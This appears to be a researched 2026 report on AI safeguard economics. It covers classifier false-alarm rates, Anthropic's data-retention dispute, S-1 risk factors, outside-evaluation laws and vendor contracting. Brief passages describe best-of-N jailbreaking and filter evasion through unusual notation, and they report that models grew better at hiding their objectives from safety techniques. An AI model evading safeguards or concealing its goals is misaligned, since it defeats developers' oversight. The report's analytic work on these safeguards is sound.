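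When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to secretly make the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models, for example by altering their prompts. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic abandoned the plan within 48 hours. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a hidden safeguard gives every user some reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

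### Why most flags are false alarms

Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it flags will be harmless if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. If its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 harmless requests a day.

- False alarms: 0.1% × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
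- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

So only about 1% of the requests the filter flags are dangerous. The filter is good at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but there are about 100,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The next table changes only the share of harmless requests that the filter flags.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
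|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

To be right about half the time, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless request in 100,000.

This matters most if people have to check the flags. At five minutes each, 10,095 flags would take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. A second automatic check costs much less than paying reviewers. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier agreed less than two ordinary classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

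Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long piece of work. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a coding session with 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one. Refusal rates per request are therefore not comparable with rates per session. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 at launch, under 5%, was per session.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Most people never ask about viruses or software flaws, so the average rate can be low even when the rate among biologists and security staff is very high. These users often have the most use for a strong model, and their employers may be paying a lot for it.

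### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic started to loosen Fable's biology safeguards in the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change mostly helped people asking more ordinary questions.

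When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Axios reported that the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This reduction seems to be the August change again, since Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Kelly specifies in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for the monitoring vendor Waxell, that this figure is per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

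Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. But it also began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of the 60% drop in interventions may come from allowing work that it used to block on purpose, rather than from making fewer mistakes. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in other respects because the new model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

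OpenAI also warned its customers that week that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and that this could slow, pause or stop a user's task. Stopping an AI agent that has been working for hours can be more disruptive than refusing a question in a chat, because someone has to find out what the agent had finished and restart it.

### The dispute over stored data

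Classifiers that check one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many exchanges. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic can recognise the pattern only if it keeps the requests and compares them.

For this reason, Anthropic introduced a new rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule affected organisations with "zero data retention", which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic promised that its employees would look at conversations only if a system flagged them for potential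 serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers would have access, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they looked.

Many businesses still objected. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data in this way would break privacy rules. Anthropic says only that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with data retention. Some have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A business that lets a new supplier hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Even Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over data retention,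 according to a headline carried with TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

Anthropic also had competition from OpenAI to consider. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* mentions that OpenAI introduced a similar policy on customer-controlled storage in August.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under EFS, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still check for stolen passwords and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any warning to the customer, and no one at Anthropic needs to read the conversation.

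EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for nearly three months. This was a considerable concession, because Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data. It presumably thought that these customers posed little risk, or that losing them would cost too much. It kept its real-time classifiers running on all traffic and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption.

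The first customers received EFS on 23 November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now store prompts and responses on their own servers, though they still had to keep them for 30 days. Kommersant, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026) that Anthropic's software scans the data every 15 minutes inside the customer's cloud. Anthropic receives a signal about a possible threat but cannot see the original text.

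| Arrangement | Where the data is kept | Who reviews suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|
| June rule, still the default | With Anthropic or a cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| Temporary exemption, from September | Nowhere after processing | Nobody reviews stored data, but real-time classifiers still run |
| EFS with customer storage, from November | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's staff |

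EFS moves some of the cost of safety from Anthropic to its customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company does not charge for the system, but that cloud providers will bill customers for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. Text takes up little space, so staff will probably cost more than storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If most alerts are false alarms, those staff will spend most of their time clearing colleagues who did nothing wrong. Looking for patterns across many requests may produce fewer false alarms than checking each request alone, but Anthropic has given no figures.

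Customer review works well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief has stolen an employee's password. A bank or law firm in that position has a strong reason to act, and its staff know what normal activity looks like. Review works less well when the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because they may control the people who receive the warning. This weakness is probably acceptable for ordinary regulated businesses.

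Not everyone has the new option. Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases, and its *Covered Models*, the list of models under these rules, still gives 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported in September that the June policy would continue for non-enterprise subscribers and that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

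### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company must file before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of these risks in which safety is a direct commercial concern.

The largest loss that safeguards could prevent is from a catastrophe involving Anthropic's own models. The company warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the possible losses. If so, a safeguard that prevents such an event protects the company from a loss it can't insure against. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned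 may decline. Investors therefore can't assume that the same spending on safety will buy as much protection in future.

Restrictions on how customers use the models can also reduce sales. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection.

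Companies have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong, so these warnings are not forecasts. Nolan suggested that they might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both seem right, since the filing is more alarming than those of other companies but more restrained than Anthropic's own public statements.

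Mowshowitz also suggested that the retention dispute may have slowed Anthropic's sales growth. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its recent standards. The possible explanations included Fable's "data retention issues" (which Anthropic discusses in the S-1), customers' dislike of recent Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. This doesn't show how much the retention rule cost. But if it reduced sales by only 1%, the loss would have been about $170 million in one quarter, so lost customers could easily be a larger expense than running the classifiers.

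### Do customers pay for safety?

Investors sometimes claim that safety attracts customers. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm inter.capital, credits the company's published safety research and legal structure with making it "the default choice" for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The firm gives no sales figures or survey results to support this explanation. The retention dispute also suggests the opposite, at least for Fable. Many of the customers who had trouble using the model were in those same industries, and a safety measure put them off.

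PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (June 2026) put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue and counted more than 1,000 with contracts worth over $1 million a year. It conservatively estimated net revenue retention at 140%, which means that a group of customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend $140, even after counting those who left or cut back. These figures do not show why businesses choose Claude. Surveys cited by inter.capital give Claude between 42% and 54% of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI, so many customers may simply think it is better at writing code.

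Part of the difficulty is that people use "safety" for several things a buyer might want:

- Privacy is about who can see the customer's data.
- Security protects the customer's systems and accounts from attackers.
- Reliability means that the model gives correct answers and is available when needed.
- Safety, in the sense that matters for release decisions, prevents the model from seriously harming anyone, including people who have no connection with the customer.

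A business gets most of the benefit of the first three, so it has an obvious reason to pay for them. But it gets only a small part of the benefit if a classifier stops a stranger from making a biological weapon.

The evidence from EFS is mostly about privacy and security. The customers Anthropic quotes praise their control over logs, encryption keys and access. Anthropic also reports that customers want protection against cyberattacks that are hard to detect. Since Anthropic chose these comments for a product launch, they are weak evidence of what customers in general think. Even taken at face value, they show businesses asking Anthropic to protect their own data and systems, and accepting safety monitoring on that condition.

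Sales after September will not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced a more capable model, looser safeguards, a new approach to data retention and an estimated 25% cut in the cost of typical work. If customers bought more, any of these changes could be the reason. A better test would be to offer similar customers the same model at the same price with different safeguards, and see which they chose.

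Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it earns no premium for Fable 5's stronger safeguards. Organisations go through vetting to get Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. But they are mostly specialists whose work Fable 5's safeguards would block, and other businesses might choose differently.

The best-documented commercial return on a safeguard is permission to sell the model. Anthropic built the stricter classifier that Fable 5 had when it returned from the June suspension because the US government was worried about harm the model might cause to people who weren't customers. Customers themselves had not asked for it.

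## Laws, lawsuits and pledges that create demand

Very few laws make a developer pay anyone outside the company for safety work. The European Union comes closest, with a voluntary code. California requires large developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and New York soon will, but a developer can lawfully answer that it used none. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors, but they face no legal penalty if they don't.

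| Instrument | Who it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Disclosure only |
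| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if they offer the model in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Disclosure only |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | None | A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| US government testing | Developers that agree to it | 2024 | None | The government does the testing free of charge |

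### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the dangers they find. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The rule on outsiders is in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance in other ways. Those that do must persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

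The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they see, but the conditions do not cover who pays them.

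The Code has an exception for a model that is similarly safe to or safer than an existing "safe reference model". The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's benchmark scores must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that add no material risk. A developer's strongest new model will rarely qualify, because it is built to score higher. The exception is more useful for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has already gone through the full process. The exception probably also favours established developers, because a company needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to have this visibility into its own models, but it may be harder to show for a rival's.

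A developer may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a lot, because the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A developer that offers too little time or money may also find that nobody suitable applies.

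Even without an exception, a developer may not have to buy anything. The rule mentions no fee, and METR assessed Anthropic's newest model without payment. But the developer must give evaluators adequate access, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

The text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Free access doesn't pay the evaluators' staff, so the work depends on people with other funding. Developers must also arrange independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate, and run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. These security rules probably create more demand for ordinary cybersecurity firms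 than for AI specialists.

A developer reports all this to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show that one of the two exceptions applied. Officials can then at least check whether the developer searched seriously for evaluators.

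The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion continued for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, enough to pay for a lot of outside testing.

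The Office has started by asking for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had urged the Office to use its powers more actively, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

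### Disclosure in California and New York

According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

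A draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audit requirement from the final law.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. They can do this in a system card, which Anthropic and OpenAI already publish. The law also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A developer that promises outside testing in its framework therefore has to carry it out, though this might lead a cautious company to promise less.

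The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's *SB 53* leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, and amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law exempts companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's model.

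Earlier drafts of New York's law also required third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped them and lowered the fines, but kept a rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the requirements for safety frameworks, including a description of third-party evaluations, come straight from California's law. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and could eventually add requirements.

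Disclosure may still create some demand, since a developer that has to report that it used no outside evaluators could look careless next to a rival that used several. But Anthropic was using outside evaluators well before the law existed.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to run controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team is to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator is then to make its own assessment. A board committee is to receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

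The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, which SpaceX attended in place of xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee review by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026)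 notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could keep its promise to hire one just by signing a contract by 31 December.

It is also unclear what the companies have promised to buy. One auditor might check that a developer ran every test its policy calls for and kept proper records, while another might try to break the safeguards. Both could call themselves external auditors, though they need different skills and would find different problems.

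Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar criticism. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour, and a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai would also have auditors disclose their commercial ties and face independent checks on the quality of their work. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, and strict rules on qualifications would favour firms like it.

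The short deadline probably favours suppliers with a product ready to sell. Desai mentions one from AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a standard examination of how a company protects data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. Developers could also give a new contract to an outside evaluator they already work with, in which case the accord would add little new work.

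### Free testing by governments

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Such testing is still voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework, created after an executive order of 2 June 2026, under which developers can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The threshold for qualifying is classified. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials were also withholding the framework document from the public. This secrecy makes it harder for vendors to know which tests the government will run for free and which they could still sell.

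Free government tests can replace paid ones if both measure the same thing. If CAISI's specialists are already attacking a model's cyber safeguards, the developer has less reason to pay a vendor to do the same. Officials who can block a release may also give more weight to a government's findings. When Anthropic was trying to get Fable 5 back on sale in June, it cited CAISI's opinion of its safeguards. Government testers might also meet the European Code's conditions for evaluators, since these concern skill, security and confidentiality. UK AISI appears to meet all three.

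In other respects, government testing adds to paid work. Public institutes concentrate on national security dangers. They don't label training data or build a developer's filters, and others have to fix the weaknesses they find. They also get little time with some models and don't test others at all. UK AISI, for example, did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A developer that relied only on public institutes would therefore sometimes have had no outside test. For Fable 5, Anthropic used both UK AISI and paid testers.

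Governments are also customers. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the European AI Office has a contract with METR. Government testing also requires resources from developers, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to support it.

### Lawsuits and age checks

Companies may also buy safety services because they fear having to pay damages. In October 2024, for example, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. Other families also sued. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed.

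That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits were probably not its only reason, since it also mentioned questions from regulators. To enforce the rule, it built a model to estimate users' ages and also used outside suppliers, including Persona, which checks people's identities. OpenAI uses Persona too, so that adults whom ChatGPT's age-prediction system has mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

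Suppose a chatbot company has 3 million users whose age is in doubt, and a vendor charges 50 cents to check each one. The checks cost $1.5 million. If the company has a 10% chance of paying $50 million in damages over harm to minors, and the checks halve that chance, they save it an expected $2.5 million, so it should buy them. If no court would hold the company responsible, the checks would still cost $1.5 million and save it nothing. These figures are invented, but they show how a change in the law can create a market for a service that already existed.

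Liability works less well for the largest dangers. It might be very hard to prove which model helped someone plan an attack, whereas a family can identify the chatbot their child used. A company also can't pay more than it has. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. A developer that expects a disaster to ruin it has little financial reason to care how much larger the damage could be.

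Lawsuits can also discourage outside testing. If an evaluator warns a developer about a flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, the evaluator's report may become evidence against the developer. A company worried about this might ask for a narrower test or for findings by phone. But a developer that acted on the report could use it as evidence of reasonable care.

### Regulators and Congress

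The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI have violated consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Neither company has to hire an evaluator to respond, but the FTC could eventually order outside reviews, as it has in some such cases. Its 2019 privacy order against Facebook requires independent assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order on AI safety would give an outside assessor recurring work for years.

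As of early December, none of the three major AI proposals before the US Congress had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The proposals would give outsiders much more influence over releases. Vendors would benefit mainly if the new regulator hired contractors, or if developers paid for extra testing to prepare for its decisions.

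### Whether to require outside evaluation

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without third-party verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes an expert report for the state, which argues that "Transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available, as tobacco companies did.

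A legal requirement would also give evaluators steadier work. They could hire and train staff expecting developers to still need them the following year, even if public interest in AI safety had faded. A developer could no longer stop using evaluators altogether after an unwelcome report, but it could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, unless somebody else chose or paid the evaluator.

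Critics worry that a requirement would become a formality. The Frontier Model Forum notes that no technical standards exist for evaluating the most advanced models, and that assessors therefore design their studies inconsistently. A law that listed specific tests now might keep poor ones in use. If it had named ExploitBench, which OpenAI found inconclusive for GPT-6 Astra, a developer could have complied by paying someone to run a test that was no longer very informative.

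A requirement would also cost small developers proportionally more. A $2 million evaluation would take 0.4% of annual revenue from a developer that makes $500 million a year, but 10% from one that makes $20 million. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford assessments. California and New York address this by reserving their stricter duties for developers with at least about $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so it can cover a company with little revenue, though the Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for support. Few small companies can afford to train a model that large, so this objection seems fairly weak for laws aimed at the most advanced developers.

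The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious problem. If every large developer had to hire one next month, many would probably get a hurried or superficial review. But evaluators have little reason to expand while developers can do without them, so the industry might take a very long time to grow by itself. California's abandoned plan for audits from 2030 was a sensible answer, although four years is a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

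## How developers choose and contract outside vendors

Few laws require developers to buy outside help, so most purchases are ordinary business decisions. A developer that needs more safety data or another round of testing can hire its own staff, pay a vendor, or do both. A vendor may have skills the developer lacks, but it will also learn things about the developer's models that competitors would like to know.

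### Hiring staff or paying a vendor

Qualified safety testers are often scarce. Testing whether a model could help someone misuse a virus requires a tester who understands both biology and language models, a combination the Frontier Model Forum calls rare. A developer may want such a tester for only a few weeks before each release. Using outsiders lets it test for many kinds of danger without employing a permanent team for each.

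The amount of safety work also varies over the year. Suppose a developer needs 40 testers for six weeks before each of three releases a year. Employing them all year at $200,000 each would cost $8 million. A vendor that charged $8,000 per tester per week would cost 40 × 18 × $8,000 = $5.76 million. At these made-up prices, hiring employees is cheaper when testing takes more than 25 weeks a year, or fewer if they have other useful work between releases. Developers that release models more often therefore have more reason to hire their own testers.

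Developers also want a second opinion and public trust, but an outsider's approval adds credibility only if the outsider was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

Developers keep work in-house mainly to protect secrets. Speed also matters, because employees can test a new snapshot the day it is ready, while a vendor may first need a contract and secure access to the model. Employees who find a weakness can explain it to the people who have to fix it, and remember it when they test the next model. If a vendor finds the weakness, some of that experience stays with the vendor, which may use it in work for a competitor.

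Vendors also charge for finding and managing people. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed financial documents showing that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to these contractors. Customers therefore pay roughly $150 for every $100 a contractor receives. A developer that hired the same people directly would save some of the difference, but it would have to recruit, check and manage them itself.

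Some companies have moved towards outside data suppliers and others away from them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in 2025 that many developers wanted to employ their own data labellers to keep their data secure. He had an interest in saying so, because Mercor also helps developers recruit. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used to rely on data from its own apps and in-house labelling, but over about a year and a half it switched to buying data on a large scale, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It did so partly because it needed records of how people do their jobs, which are rarely on the public web. In August 2026 it made a new company-level department, "AI Data and Safety", responsible for finding and buying data for the whole group.

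### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks work the developer has already done. The outsider might repeat some tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. This can expose programming errors, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question. However, the outsider needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the developer may be unable to share them all securely.

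An outsider can also check a result without running any tests. They can ask whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise requires real attacking skill or just a talent for puzzles. They can also examine whether the developer's argument that the model is safe follows from its test results. A common mistake in such arguments is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But reviewers who only read documents learn how the developer intended its safeguards to work, and may miss how they fail under attack.

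When the aim is robustness, outsiders choose their own methods. The Forum mentions METR, which has its own tasks for measuring how well a model can do AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Red teaming is another such method. A chemist, for instance, might write a compound in an unusual notation that a filter does not recognise.

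Supplementation means outsiders add to the developer's own team. They may design a test in a field where the developer has no specialists, or help during a busy period before a launch.

When a developer cites outside help as a reason to trust its model, the purpose of that help matters. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 was mostly confirmation, because it relied heavily on Anthropic's own material, while UK AISI tested robustness by trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Robustness tests usually provide stronger evidence, since the developer has less influence over the result.

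The Forum suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may need both confirmation and robustness testing. It also says that outside assessment complements internal work rather than replaces it. That position suits the Forum's members, which are the developers being assessed, but they also know their own systems better than any outside assessor could.

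### From scope to renewal

A developer buys safety work in roughly the same steps it uses to buy other professional services. Reporters and the Forum have described some of these steps for AI vendors. The rest of this account, including the pilot and most of the pricing options, is based on general business practice.

The developer and vendor first agree on the scope. For a red-teaming project, the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving testers a clear list of allowed and forbidden content, along with the weaknesses the developer already knows about. Without the content list, the two sides may later argue over whether an answer counts as a failure. If testers aren't told about the known weaknesses, the developer may pay them to find those weaknesses again.

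The developer then reviews the vendor's security. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and wants developers to share no more than the work requires. Data vendors need similar checks, since their contractors may handle unreleased products.

Confidentiality terms cover what the vendor may disclose and what it may reuse. An evaluator's terms may also cover what it can publish. A data vendor's contract can stop it from passing on the developer's files, but it is much harder to stop the vendor's staff from applying what they have learned to the next customer's project.

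Many buyers of services commission a pilot, a small first order, to judge the work before spending more. A pilot can mislead because a vendor hoping for a large order has a strong incentive to put its best people on the pilot.

The price can work in several ways, which put the risk of delay on different people.

| Price basis | Who pays if the work takes longer than expected | Main risk for the developer |
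|---|---|---|
| Per task | The vendor | Rushed work |
| Per hour | The developer | Slow work |
| Fixed fee for a project | The vendor | The vendor does the minimum the contract allows |
| Retainer, a regular payment for being available | Depends on the hours agreed | Paying for weeks with little to do |

If a developer orders 1,000 difficult examples at $100 each, it pays $100,000 however long the work takes. At $60 an hour, it pays $90,000 if each example takes an hour and a half, but $120,000 if each takes two hours. Paying by the task makes sense if the developer can easily recognise a bad example. If it can't, paying by the hour at least gives the worker no reason to hurry.

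Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) put the price of one expert annotation at up to $100. Prices in China can be higher for more elaborate material. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complex task involving several software tools. These prices are for training data in general, much of which is unrelated to safety.

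When a vendor subcontracts, some of the developer's money may never reach the people doing the work. In one example from 虎嗅网, a 5 million yuan order passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The suppliers labelled the first 5% of the order carefully and padded out the other 95%. The example comes from an account of bad practice in China's market, and it is unclear from that account how common this is. But it shows why a buyer should not inspect only the first delivery. If 95% of an order is bad, three items picked at random from the whole order would all be good only about once in 8,000 tries. A contract can also forbid subcontracting without the developer's permission.

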